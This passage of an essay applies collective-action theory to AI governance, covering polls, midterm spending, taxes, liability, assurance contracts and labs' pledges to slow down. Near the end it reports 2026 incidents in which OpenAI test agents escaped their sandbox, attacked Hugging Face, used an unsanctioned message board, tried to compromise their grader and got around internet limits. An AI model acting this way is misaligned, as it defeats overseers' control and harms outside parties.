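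Suppose the ruler takes 3 from one of two groups, and each group loses 1 if it challenges him. If both challenge him, the victim recovers its 3, but the other group only loses 1. The other group therefore stays out, especially if the ruler shares some of the proceeds with it. If this happens only once, the ruler can safely abuse one group.

If the groups expect to face the ruler year after year, they can protect each other. If refusing to help today would leave a group without help later, so that it lost 3 every year, then paying 1 now is worthwhile as long as the group values next year's income at a quarter or more of this year's. A ruler who expects both groups to respond leaves both alone.

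Like the buyers, the groups must agree on what counts as abuse, or the ruler can do anything they disagree about. Weingast thought citizens rarely solve this problem spontaneously, and that constitutions and pacts help by stating the limits on the ruler in advance. In England in the 1680s, the Tories tolerated the crown's attacks on their Whig opponents until James II turned on them as well. The two parties then helped remove him, and their settlement listed things that no monarch could do.

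Citizens who want to restrain AI developers, or a government that misuses AI, need to agree on which act by a company or an official should bring them all out in protest. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reported that about eight in ten US adults thought it very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control. Most people agree on that goal, but it doesn't specify such an act.

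### What the polls asked

The American figures in the table below come from The Straits Times and from Labow (2026), *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, except the figure for the middle answer to the question about pace, which comes from the Los Angeles Times. The questions are paraphrased.

| Country and poll | People asked | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, AP-NORC, September 2026 | 2,140 | Is AI developing too fast, too slowly or at about the right pace? | 64% too fast, 8% too slowly, 27% about right |
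| US, Reuters/Ipsos, September 2026 | 1,277 | Would slowing AI development be good or bad? | 55% good, 13% bad |
| US, Reuters/Ipsos, same poll | 1,277 | Is it more important to develop AI safely or to stay ahead of the world? | 73% safely, 23% ahead |
| Britain, YouGov for Control AI, January 2025 | 2,344 | Should developers have to prove that systems are safe before release? | 87% in favour |
| UK, Ada Lovelace and Alan Turing Institutes, published March 2025 | 3,513 | Would laws and regulation make you more comfortable with AI? | 72% yes |
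| Australia, University of Melbourne and KPMG, published 2025 | About 1,000 | Does AI need regulation? | 77% yes |

In all the polls, people want more caution, but the polls don't all measure the same thing. The British and Australian surveys listed here were about regulation rather than speed, and they predate the incidents of 2026. It is also easy to favour proof of safety when the question includes no trade-offs. Control AI and the Future of Life Institute both campaign for restrictions on advanced AI, so they had an interest in the results. Roussel and colleagues cite the Institute's polling for the finding that 64 per cent of Americans oppose developing superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable.

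People agree less when asked about rivals. In CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), a YouGov survey of 2,051 US adults, most people thought the country had to develop AI faster than China, although they also wanted development to slow down. Very few wanted to stop it completely. In the AP-NORC poll, slightly under half thought it highly important for AI policy to help the country compete with China. These views are consistent if a person hopes that both countries will slow down and the United States will stay ahead. But Congress can't guarantee this by law, and the polls don't show what people would choose if China didn't slow down.

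### Who paid for the midterms

Two networks of super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited money on elections independently of candidates, fought over AI in the November 2026 midterms. Leading the Future wanted light federal regulation, and its backers included the investor Marc Andreessen and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Public First wanted stricter rules and had support from Anthropic and Dario Amodei. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* gives these figures:

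| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Total spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million, by its own count |
| Congressional candidates who won | 41 of 48, with two races not yet called | 10 of 17 |
| Spending on Alex Bores's primary | $8 million against him | $15 million for him |

The win rates are a poor measure of influence, because Leading the Future backed many candidates in safe seats. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) found that by late October only 5 per cent of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Bores, who had written New York's AI law, lost his primary even though his supporters spent nearly twice as much as his opponents. Defeating him also cost Leading the Future a donation, because Brockman dropped plans to give it another $25 million after OpenAI employees protested.

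Winning candidates also don't always do what their donors want. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, who became Florida's governor-elect, but he publicly supported state AI rules that the group's funders opposed.

Elon Musk spent far more. NDTV Profit puts the total above $445 million and Mother Jones' *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026) at $474 million, but he was supporting Republicans and conservative groups generally as well as pro-AI candidates. In the *National Pre-election Study* (2026), a survey of 3,915 likely voters, 62 per cent said one person should not be allowed to give hundreds of millions to a campaign.

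Companies also lobby officials between elections. In 2024, OpenAI disclosed spending $1.76 million on federal lobbying, and Anthropic disclosed $720,000. These sums are small compared with the election spending, but they pay for regular access to the people who write the details of laws, which advertisements don't provide.

### Organisation, salience or disagreement?

Olson's theory predicts that a few companies with a lot at stake will organise more easily than millions of citizens with a little at stake each. This doesn't fully explain the lack of federal law, because the industry's network and its opponents' network spent similar amounts. But technology money paid for much of both campaigns, so the similar spending isn't evidence that ordinary citizens had overcome free riding. Public First is closer to Olson's privileged group, in which one member pays for everybody. However, the donors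 decide how the money is spent. Anthropic wants AI to succeed commercially, and the rules it supports may be less strict than many voters would like.

The votes on data centres are harder to explain by money alone. *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026) reports that voters favoured limits in 40 of 41 local contests on 3 November. According to Mother Jones, citizens rather than elected officials first proposed more than half of the measures. Data Center Resistance, an advocacy group, estimated that technology companies and their allies had outspent local campaigns by about 100 to 1. Even if that estimate is much too high, the side that spent less won nearly everywhere.

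Olson's theory can explain part of this. A town is a much smaller group than a country, its residents bear the noise and the higher electricity bills, and a local petition is easy to organise. Towns where people were already angry were also more likely to hold a vote. But the ballot itself matters, because it gives an executive at a rich company and a retired teacher one vote each, and lets residents decide a single issue without choosing a party.

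However, voters were mostly not deciding whether AI was safe. Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) describes a survey of 1,000 adults in which 65 per cent opposed data centres in their own communities. Asked why, 28 per cent of respondents mentioned the environment, 15 per cent their quality of life and 10 per cent utility costs. Only 13 per cent expressed distrust of AI or its industry.

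The measures were also narrower than the headlines suggested. Bonatesta counted five full bans and twelve partial ones among the 27 approved measures that limited or opposed data centres. National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) notes that several apply only to data centres above a certain size, such as 25 megawatts, or only for a set period, such as 180 days. It also predicts that existing data centres will become more valuable as new ones become harder to build. A town that refuses a data centre gets the local benefit it wanted, but the developer can look for another town. The vote might raise the cost of computing power, but slowing AI development would take many such refusals.

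Salience, meaning how much an issue matters to people when they vote, explains more of the gap at the federal level. Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms* cites an NBC exit poll in which 56 per cent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. But a voter can have several major factors. Boston 25 News' *How key demographic groups voted in the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that in a survey of about 80,000 voters, most named the economy or the state of democracy as the top issue facing the country. A voter who thinks AI is moving too fast may still choose a candidate for other reasons, and a member of Congress who knows this has less to fear from ignoring AI.

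Such a voter also had no clear party to support. Labow reports that 23 per cent of adults trusted Democrats more on AI, 21 per cent trusted Republicans more, and 39 per cent trusted neither to do a good job. The researchers in Talking Points Memo found that opponents of data centres were more likely to support Democrats, even after allowing for party and ideology, but a single survey can't show whether data centres changed anyone's vote.

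The process for passing federal laws makes inaction even easier. A bill has to pass the House and the Senate and normally avoid a presidential veto. Leading the Future's spokesman pointed out that AI regulation would need 60 votes in the Senate. A bill with a 70 per cent chance at each of three independent stages would become law only about 34 per cent of the time. Opponents need to win at only one stage, so the same amount of money helps them more than it helps supporters.

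Low salience and the difficulty of passing any law therefore explain federal inaction better than a lack of money among supporters of regulation. Real disagreement adds to the problem when a proposal has a downside, such as losing ground to China. But some of the gap between concern and action may be delay. Opposition to AI grew during 2026, and the newly elected Congress does not sit until January 2027. If it also does nothing, even though members are losing votes over AI, Olson's explanation will look stronger.

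### Asking a smaller group

One person's vote almost never decides a national election, so a voter has little reason to spend weeks studying AI and can free ride on those who do. A citizens' assembly reduces this problem by choosing a small group at random, paying members for their time and letting them question experts. In a group of 60, each member has a real chance of affecting the recommendations.

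Belgium brought together 60 randomly chosen residents over three weekends in 2024, when it held the presidency of the Council of the EU, to give politicians recommendations on AI. Britain's People's Panel on AI, which observed the fringe events around the AI Safety Summit in November 2023, had only 11 members. Neither group had the power to make policy. Ireland's assembly on abortion had more effect because the government put the question to a referendum in 2018, in which 66 per cent voted for change. An AI assembly would also need a parliament or a referendum to put its conclusions into effect.

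Assemblies are also slow and expensive, which is one reason researchers have tried using AI to help people deliberate. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested a system called the Habermas Machine, after the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Groups of typically about five people considered political questions such as whether to lower the voting age.

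Each participant first wrote an opinion in private. A language model drafted several possible group statements, and a second model predicted how each participant would rank them. The system used these rankings to simulate an election and showed the group the leading statements. Participants then wrote criticisms, the system produced revised statements, and the group chose between them.

The experiments involved 5,734 people in total. Participants preferred the system's statements to those of human mediators 56 per cent of the time. After deliberation, agreement within groups rose by about 8 percentage points on average. The revised statements also took account of minority criticisms instead of simply repeating the majority view. Tessler and his colleagues found similar effects in a virtual assembly of about 200 people recruited to represent the UK population.

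These are useful but modest gains. The human mediators were not professionals, so the comparison doesn't show that the system could replace a skilled chair. Participants agreed on wording, which is easier than agreeing on a law that would cost some of them money. An AI company would also have a conflict of interest if it supplied the mediator for a debate about regulating AI companies. If thousands of groups used the same model, any slant in its drafts would affect all of them, producing shared errors that violate the independence Condorcet's theorem assumes.

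A single agreed statement can also hide a lasting division. Sara Fish and colleagues developed an alternative called generative social choice, which uses a language model to find several statements and gives each sizeable group of like-minded people its fair share of them. In a pilot with 100 US residents on how far chatbots should adapt to their users, 93 said that the five chosen statements mostly or perfectly captured their views. In 2025, Niclas Boehmer, Fish and Ariel Procaccia extended the method to cases where the model's estimates of people's preferences are imperfect. For AI policy, several statements might be more useful to a legislator than one compromise, because they would show which groups would accept slower development and on what conditions.

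### No votes across borders

A democracy can bind only the people within its territory. American adults make up roughly 3 per cent of the world's population, but they elect the government with the most authority over OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. A voter in Lagos bears some of the risk from a model trained in California but has no say in its training. A US senator who reduced that risk would gain no votes from the Nigerians who benefited, and might lose votes at home if the precautions were expensive.

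The European Union is a partial exception, since voters in 27 countries elect a parliament that helped pass the AI Act. Deliberation can also cross borders more easily than voting. In 2023, Meta and Stanford University brought together 1,545 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States to discuss AI chatbots, though the participants could only give advice.

People in different countries might not vote the same way on AI even if they had the chance. In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey of 25 countries, half of American adults were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI, compared with 16 per cent in South Korea. A voter who would accept slower AI development only if other countries slowed down too cannot express that condition on a ballot. Governments would have to negotiate it, and each is accountable only to its own public, or to no public.

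## What can money, prices and contracts do?

The voter in Lagos can still buy access to the Californian model for a few dollars. Trade connects people who share no government, so money and contracts are obvious candidates for coordinating across borders.

### How money helps strangers cooperate

Barter requires two people who each want what the other has. Suppose a stranger has a one in ten chance of having what a trader wants, and a separate one in ten chance of wanting what the trader offers. A swap then takes 100 meetings on average. With money, the trader needs about ten meetings to find a buyer and ten more to find a seller. In models they began publishing in 1989, the economists Nobuhiro Kiyotaki and Randall Wright showed that people will accept money that is useless in itself if they expect others to accept it later, which makes money a convention, like driving on the right.

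In *Money is Memory* (1998), Narayana Kocherlakota described money as a substitute for a record of what everyone has contributed. If a village kept a complete record of who had helped whom, people could use it to reward those who had helped others, and it would make possible everything that money does. No large society has such a record, but a banknote is rough evidence that its holder supplied something of value.

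Prices also spread information that no single person has. In a 1945 essay, Friedrich Hayek gave the example of tin becoming scarce. The price rises, and manufacturers worldwide use less tin without having to know whether a mine has closed or somebody has found a new use for the metal.

The price of an AI model reflects what customers will pay for its abilities and what chips, electricity and researchers cost. It leaves out the risk to people outside the sale. Suppose releasing a model a month early is worth 10 to the developer and its customers but causes 30 in expected harm to everyone else. The developer releases it early, spends the profits on more chips, and attracts investors to the industry, some of whom fund its rivals. Prices direct resources to what buyers want, as Hayek described, and here that speeds up the race between developers.

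### Taxes and permits

A tax can add the missing cost. The usual rule, from the English economist Arthur Pigou, is to set the tax equal to the harm an activity does to others. In the spillover game, a developer that doesn't take care deprives each of the other nine of 1, so the tax would be 9. A fine of just over 2 would be enough to make these developers take care, but a tax equal to the harm also works when their costs differ. A developer for which care cost 12 would pay the tax instead of taking care, which is the better result because its care would bring the group only 10.

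With tradable permits, the government fixes a total, such as the computing power that developers may use for training, and lets developers buy and sell shares of it. Martin Weitzman showed in 1974 that when costs are uncertain, fixing the quantity is better than fixing the price if the harm from each extra unit rises faster than the cost of cutting each extra unit. This condition would hold for AI if the harm rises sharply once total computing power passes some threshold. But a cap on the industry's total does little if the danger comes from the single largest model.

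Permits also suit carbon dioxide better than AI. A tonne of the gas does the same harm whoever emits it, so it doesn't matter who buys the permit. A careless AI developer does more harm than a careful one with the same computing power, and the careless one may be able to bid more for permits because it spends less on safety. A tax on computing power has a similar flaw, unless the rate depends on how careful the developer is, which is hard to measure.

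Governments may also set the tax rate too high. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) cites an earlier model in which taxes on unsafe development and subsidies for safe development can both reduce risk, but only taxes can suppress too much innovation. That model leaves out international competition, which gives each government a reason to set the rate too low.

Andrei and Garlappi (2025), in *The Quiet Hand of Regulation*, propose payments that depend on what happens later, so that nobody needs to know the harm in advance. Each firm pays according to how far its activity exceeds the market average, at a rate tied to a public outcome. If the outcome were the number of serious AI accidents, the rate might be 5 per unit in a bad year. A developer 2 units above the average would then pay 10, and one 2 units below would receive 10. A developer that privately expected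 accidents would cut back to avoid paying, so the scheme would use its knowledge without making it disclose what it knows. This could work for frequent accidents, but it would be less useful against a one-time disaster that leaves nobody able to collect.

To tax AI, a government has to measure something, such as chips or sales, but it doesn't need a complete picture of AI. Potts (2025) therefore overstates the difficulty in *Governing Hyperobjects* when he argues that the usual tools will fail because AI is too large and too widely spread for any regulator to observe from outside. He accepts that a particular model is easy to locate. He would prefer rules built into software, which people and machines would govern together, but he doesn't show that such rules would restrain a developer that wanted to race.

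### Liability and insurance

Liability makes a developer pay after an accident, so officials don't have to estimate the risk beforehand. Its weakness is that a developer can't pay more than it is worth. If a developer worth $100 billion runs a 1 per cent risk of causing $1 trillion in damage, the expected damage is $10 billion, but the developer's own expected loss is only $1 billion.

Compulsory insurance could correct this. An insurer that had to pay the whole trillion would charge at least $10 billion and would have good reason to inspect the developer's work and offer a discount for care. But an insurer with $50 billion couldn't pay a trillion either. Its expected loss would be $500 million, and competition could push the premium down towards that figure. Insurance therefore helps only up to the amount that insurers can pay. The United States faced the same problem with nuclear power.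 It made reactor operators share the cost of a large accident but limited what they owed in total, which leaves victims or taxpayers to bear the rest.

Insurers also have no records of AI catastrophes from which to calculate a premium. An insurer that put the chance of a catastrophe at 0.1 per cent would charge $1 billion to cover $1 trillion in losses, while one that put it at 5 per cent would charge $50 billion. A developer free to choose would buy from the most optimistic insurer, much as the most optimistic developer decides the outcome in the unilateralist's curse.

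Hadfield and Freedman, in *What Markets Can and Can't Do for AI Governance*, add that insurers can't price AI risk until the law makes clear who is liable. They want governments to license independent organisations to test AI systems, so that insurers could charge verified developers less. Under a bill in Ohio, a court would presume that a verified developer had taken reasonable care unless someone proved otherwise. The presumption would encourage developers to have their systems tested, but it would also protect a developer whose system had a danger the tests missed.

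The legal scholar Gabriel Weil has suggested that courts charge developers for the risk of large accidents when smaller ones happen. Suppose a hundred minor accidents of some kind happen for every catastrophe that costs $1 trillion. A court could add $10 billion to the damages for each minor accident, an amount a large developer could pay. However, the court would have to guess the ratio, and the method fails if the catastrophe comes first.

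### Cheaper computing power

Instead of penalising carelessness, a government or cloud provider could sell computing power more cheaply to careful developers. Jensen and colleagues found that this can backfire. In their model, developers buy computing power and divide it between performance and safety. Each one's chance of winning is its share of the total performance. Its performance, p, and its odds of avoiding a disaster, s, are

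p = B × (computing power for performance)^β

s = A × (computing power for safety)^α ÷ p^θ.

Here A and B measure how productive the developer is, α and β measure how quickly safety and performance grow with computing power, and θ measures how much harder a system is to make safe as it becomes more capable. A developer that doubles its computing power for both safety and performance multiplies its odds of avoiding a disaster by 2^(α − θβ). With α and β both at 0.5, odds of 4 to 1 improve to about 4.8 to 1 if θ is 0.5, but fall to about 3.4 to 1 if θ is 1.5. If developers are identical, cheaper computing power therefore makes the race safer when θ is below α/β and more dangerous when θ is above α/β.

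A large enough subsidy for only one developer can make disaster very unlikely, because the rival can no longer compete and the favoured developer can afford to spend heavily on safety. A smaller subsidy may raise the risk instead. The result assumes that a better system doesn't bring a larger prize. If it did, the leader would have a reason to hurry even without a rival. The policy would also give one company enormous power at public expense.

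It isn't always best to subsidise the more careful developer, either. It is best if only the winner can cause a disaster and the careful developer's rival thinks safety is extremely easy to achieve. When their beliefs are closer, the same money may do more good if it goes to the rival. Jensen and colleagues also consider developers that differ in how bad they think a disaster would be. In many cases it is better to subsidise the less worried one, because a lead reduces its temptation to cut corners, while the more worried one won't cut many corners to catch up. These are numerical results for the parameter values tested, not proofs.

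None of these subsidies comes with conditions, so a developer can use the cheap computing power to go faster. A discount that depended on reaching a certain level of safety would be one of Olson's selective incentives. Jensen and colleagues leave such discounts for later research.

### Sharing the winner's gains

Developers have less reason to race if they have less to lose by coming second. In Armstrong and colleagues' model with µ = 2, two teams at maximum enmity that know only their own capabilities face a 33 per cent chance of disaster. If the winner must give the loser a third of its gains, the loser ends up with half as much as the winner. This has the same effect as lowering enmity to 0.5, and the chance of disaster falls to 19 per cent.

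The best-known proposal of this kind is the Windfall Clause, which Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues published in 2020. AI companies would promise in advance to donate part of any profits that amounted to a substantial fraction of the world's output. The promise would cost companies little on average because such profits are unlikely. But the money would go to humanity in general, so the losing companies would get little of it. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, at maximum enmity, such a donation wouldn't make the teams any safer, because it reduces the gain from winning and the loss from a disaster in the same proportion. Sam Altman's 2021 proposal to tax large companies in shares and distribute the shares to American citizens has the same limitation. Both schemes might make the results of a race fairer, but they would do less to slow it.

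Paying the loser directly has more effect. Jensen and colleagues cite work by Stafford and Trager in which the leader gains by sharing some technology with a laggard that agrees to leave the race, provided the two are not too close in capability. But developers are most tempted to cut corners when the race is close. Money also can't make up for everything a loser fears. A share of the profits won't make a government feel safe if it expects its rival to use advanced AI for military domination.

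### Assurance contracts

An assurance contract is a pledge that binds only if enough others make it too. On crowdfunding sites, for example, backers pay only if a project reaches its target. But only 36 per cent of projects on Kickstarter had succeeded by October 2018, according to *Donation-Based Crowdfunding with Refund Bonuses* (Cason and Zubrickas, 2019).

*The private provision of public goods via dominant assurance contracts* (Tabarrok, 1998) illustrates the weakness with a town that needs a dike. If the mayor promises to start work only when everyone has agreed to help, nobody risks wasting effort. But a person who expects a neighbour to refuse has no reason to agree. With 25 people, the game has over 33 million equilibria, and the town gets its dike in only one of them.

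Tabarrok's solution is to pay people who pledge if the contract fails. Suppose ten people each value a good at 10, and an organiser asks each to pledge 6. If all ten pledge, the organiser collects 60 and provides the good. If anyone refuses, nobody pays, and the organiser gives 1 to each person who pledged. Each person then faces these payoffs:

| The other nine | Pledge | Refuse |
|---|---|---|
| All pledge | 4 | 0 |
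| At least one refuses | 1 | 0 |

Pledging is better in both rows, so each person should pledge regardless of what the others do. Tabarrok calls this a dominant assurance contract. If the good costs 50, the organiser makes a profit of 10. The organiser would owe up to 9 in bonuses if somebody refused, but expects never to pay them because the offer of a bonus persuades everyone to pledge. Deposit insurance works similarly, since savers who know they will get their money back have no reason to start a run on the bank.

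The contract loses much of its force if fewer than ten pledges are enough. Suppose the organiser needs only eight:

| Others who pledge | Pledge | Refuse |
|---|---|---|
| 6 or fewer | 1 | 0 |
| 7 | 4 | 0 |
| 8 or 9 | 4 | 10 |

A person who expects at least eight others to pledge now does better to free ride. The bonus still prevents complete failure, because anyone could gain 1 by pledging if nobody else did. In the equilibria where nobody chooses at random, exactly eight people pledge, but everyone would rather be one of the two who don't, as in a game of chicken. If they can't agree on who pays and all pledge with the same probability, that probability is about 74 per cent in equilibrium, and the contract succeeds 48 per cent of the time. Without the bonus, it succeeds 34 per cent of the time, or never if everyone expects everyone else to refuse.

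Experiments suggest that bonuses help. When people could contribute to several projects at once, Cason and Zubrickas found that bonuses raised the success rate from 30 to 60 per cent. In *Early refund bonuses increase successful crowdfunding* (2021), Cason, Tabarrok and Zubrickas found that giving bonuses only to early contributors was also very effective. In a later experiment, owners had a reason to hold out because those who refused to sell could earn more if enough others sold. Marginal Revolution's *Breaking Ground* (2026) reports that in the second half of the sessions, groups with the bonus reached the threshold nearly twice as often as groups without it. Tabarrok invented the contract and is an author of the last two experiments, so replication by others would be useful.

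The contract works less well when the organiser doesn't know how much people value the good. If their values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the most profitable contract requires about half of them to sign, and it succeeds about half the time. *Scaling Laws for Dominant Assurance Contracts* shows that the expected profit grows only with the square root of the group's size. Tabarrok wrote that it grows in proportion to the size, but his formula also gives the square root. People pay because their signature might decide whether the contract succeeds, and in a large group it rarely does. Even if the good costs nothing to produce, the organiser can expect to collect only about 13 per cent of the good's total value from ten people, 4 per cent from 100 and 0.4 per cent from 10,000.

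### A contract to pause

That last problem matters less for AI developers because there are few of them. In the spillover game, each of ten developers gets 7 if all take care and 0 if none does. Suppose a contract took effect only if all ten signed, and otherwise paid a small bonus to those who had signed. Signing would then be the best choice for each developer, even though the game is a prisoner's dilemma. No developer could race while the others held back, because if one refused to sign, the others would not be bound either.

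The developers would still have to keep the contract. In Tabarrok's version people pledge money, which a court can collect, but a developer that has promised to take care still gains 2 by secretly breaking its promise. Each developer would therefore have to hand over a deposit of more than 2, which it would lose if it cheated. Like a fine, the deposit would have to be larger if inspectors missed some cheating. The developers would also need to define when a pause begins and what work must stop. *Coordinated Pausing* proposes that they pause when any developer's model fails tests for dangerous capabilities.

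Requiring all ten signatures gives every developer a veto. One that thinks the danger is small, or expects to win, would refuse, and the other nine would collect their bonuses and keep racing. Lowering the threshold to eight removes the veto but lets two developers race while the other eight pause. Those two can ruin the pause, because it is more like a weakest-link good than like a dike, which protects the town even if two families didn't help to build it.

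Somebody also has to pay the bonus, which must be more than a failed pledge would cost the developer. That cost could be large if investors took the signature as a sign that the company was about to stop work. A developer could also sign only for the money and good publicity if it was sure a rival would refuse. In Cato Unbound's *Making Markets Work Better* (2017), Tabarrok suggests that private contracts could pay for bridges and canals but that the largest public goods, such as armies and fleets, may need different institutions.

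Researchers, rather than companies, could sign such a contract, each promising to stop work on more capable models for some months if enough colleagues across the industry did the same. They would risk their jobs, and some their visas. The pause wouldn't require every researcher, so each would again be tempted to leave it to the others.

### Bargaining by machine

Ronald Coase argued in 1960 that if legal rights are clear and bargaining costs nothing, the people affected by an externality can settle it between themselves. Suppose that releasing a model early is worth $50 million to a developer and costs each of a million people an expected $80, or $80 million in all. If the people have the right to forbid the release, the developer can't afford to buy their consent. If the developer has the right to go ahead, they can pay it $55 each to wait. The developer waits in either case, and the law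 affects only whether the people have to pay it to do so.

But bargaining takes time, as Coase emphasised. If that time costs each person $40, a $55 deal costs them $95 in total, which is more than the harm it prevents, so the developer goes ahead. If an AI agent could negotiate for each person for $1, the deal would leave everyone $24 better off. Krier, who leads a policy team at Google DeepMind but was writing in a personal capacity, argues in *Coasean Bargaining at Scale* that such agents could make bargaining practical for very large groups. Agents might also pass on information that prices leave out. In an example from Cosmos Institute's *The Division of Judgment*, a man's agent has information about why he wants a book (he is training for a new profession), while the price shows only what the book costs.

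The main difficulty is that people can still free ride even when negotiation is easy. Each of the million people would be safer if the others paid the developer to wait, so each could try to avoid paying by telling their agent to say they don't mind the risk. By the square-root rule, a refund bonus could raise only about 0.04 per cent of what the delay was worth to a group that large. In the discussion under *Scaling Laws for Dominant Assurance Contracts*, its author suggests that advanced AI might do better by predicting how much each person values a good. The AI would then know a great deal about everyone, and *The Division of Judgment* warns that the same agents could be used for central control.

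Another objection, from a reader of Krier's essay on the Cosmos Institute site, is that the two sides may compete to have the better negotiator. Krier concedes that agents shift some costs to computing and protecting privacy, but expects a large saving overall. But bargaining could become cheaper while its results become less fair. An AI developer could use a better agent than the people it bargains with, and might even supply their agent. *The Coasean Singularity?*, a study of AI agents in consumer markets, predicts that much will depend on whether agents work within one company's platform or across several. Agents also can't decide who holds the legal right to begin with. Until a law settles whether people may refuse to bear a risk from AI, neither side knows who should pay.

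Rival companies have a different problem. They are few and can easily afford lawyers, but they lack a safe way to reveal what they would accept. Forethought expects AI to help groups find deals and hold each other to account. Suppose one company's ideal joint pause is six months and another's is four. Each tells a mediator in confidence, and the mediator announces the shorter period. Neither gains by lying, since a false answer could only move the result further from what it wanted.

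An accountant both companies trusted could do this today. An AI mediator on sealed hardware could also examine secret evidence about their models and then erase it. But the companies would have to trust whoever built the mediator, and the companies themselves build the best models.

If the deal also includes compensation, the companies again have a reason to lie. The leader will exaggerate what a pause would cost it, and the laggard will understate what a pause is worth to it. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that when a buyer and a seller each know only their own valuation, and it is uncertain whether a deal would benefit both, no voluntary arrangement can secure every worthwhile deal without outside money. This holds however skilled the mediator is, so a government that adds money might help the companies more than a better negotiator would.

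## Can rival AI companies agree to slow down together?

By December 2026, the leading AI companies had made many promises but had not agreed on a pace of development. They also faced one lawsuit for slowing down together and another for not stopping. Yet they ought to be as well placed as any group to hold back together without a government forcing them to, since they are few, they follow one another closely, and several of their leaders say they want to slow down.

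### Promises each company made for itself

In May 2024, at an AI summit in Seoul, 16 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, promised to publish the level of risk they would consider intolerable. They also promised not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risk below that level. Their deadline for publishing was the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, by which time xAI had only a draft. In late 2025, METR counted 12 companies with published policies, 10 of which had signed in Seoul, so six of the 16 had apparently not published one. Each company could set its own limit and decide for itself whether a model had reached it.

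Anthropic had gone further than most developers by adopting a policy in 2023 of pausing the training of more capable models if it lacked adequate safeguards for them, but it removed that pledge in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic's reason was that if careful developers paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. A developer that expected its rivals to race would reason this way in both the spillover game and the all-or-nothing game. The decision therefore suggests that Anthropic doubted its rivals would pause, but it doesn't show which game Anthropic thought it was playing.

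A few months later, Anthropic pledged to slow down, but only if every rival did the same. Tech Trenches' critical blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* repeats its author's June description of this as "a pledge that never has to be kept, because one of them never will". The pledge resembled an assurance contract, but without a bonus for joining or a deposit to lose.

### The summer of 2026

In July 2026, about 1,200 AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their isolated environment, and hundreds of them attacked the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to the law firm Holland & Knight, the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unsanctioned message board and tried to compromise the system grading them.

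The employees' statement, "Pacing the Frontier", dates from the same month. It asked only for the means to slow down, so people could sign it whether or not they thought it was already time to do so. Worried employees also disagreed about what to do in the meantime. Joe Benton, who left a safety team at Anthropic in September, wrote that many safety researchers felt their companies were "trapped in a race". In the Associated Press article *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Says AI Industry Needs to Slow Down* (2026), he describes their choice as either stopping and letting less conscientious people take their place, or continuing and perhaps taking part in enormous harm.

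*AI leaders beg* (2026), Ya Libnan's reprint of an Axios article, reports that by late November many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic believed their companies' most powerful internal models were no longer safe to release, and that some wanted to stop training new ones. Amodei still considered a halt infeasible and undesirable.

After the attack, OpenAI slowed down on its own. In *Path to Astra* (2026), it described a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. It also delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August. Six days later it began releasing GPT-6 Astra, its most capable model. In late September, after an agent got around limits on its internet access, OpenAI paused training a second time and said it would resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards. Anthropic, after similar but less severe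 incidents, also paused some of its riskier training for several weeks in August.

These pauses are weak evidence of restraint for the sake of the group. A company whose agents have just broken into another company has good reason to stop and fix the problem even if it has no rivals.

### Amodei's plan and the replies

On 12 September, Amodei (2026) called for a joint slowdown in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, giving two reasons. The first was that since roughly that summer, AI had been advancing much faster because it was helping to build its own successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. The second was the attack on Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm of agents with similar aims but greater abilities could take over the entire internet.

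Amodei thought a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of later ones. Current models could teach them a great deal, and an extra year or two of research might greatly reduce the risk. He proposed three steps:

1. Every frontier developer gives outside evaluators continuing access to its systems, much like an employee's, so that they can check whether it does what it claims.
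2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones.

A company can take the first step alone, as Anthropic has committed to do, and this step deals with the hidden progress that makes pacing harder in Fudenberg and Koh's model. The collective action problem between companies arises at the second step. Holland & Knight suggest that companies might agree on checkpoints. For example, if a model could break into software at a certain rate, it would have to pass particular safety tests before its developer continued. Companies could also limit the computing power they use for training, or how far they let AI improve AI.

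The heads of three rival laboratories replied the same day, at times that come from Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*:

| Time in New York | Who replied | Response | Specific commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 11 a.m. | Elon Musk, SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | "Dario is right" | None |
| 12.30 p.m. | Sam Altman, OpenAI | Agreed on the need to "pace the frontier" | Outside evaluators |
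| 7 p.m. | Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | "The direction is correct" | None |

Financial Express' *'We must slow the pace'* quotes Altman as saying "we will do the same" about the evaluators. Nobody promised to develop AI at any particular speed. That night David Sacks, a technology adviser to President Trump, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to pace themselves without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, people would know the plan was an attempt at regulatory capture, in which companies shape regulation to suit themselves.

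### When holding back may be illegal

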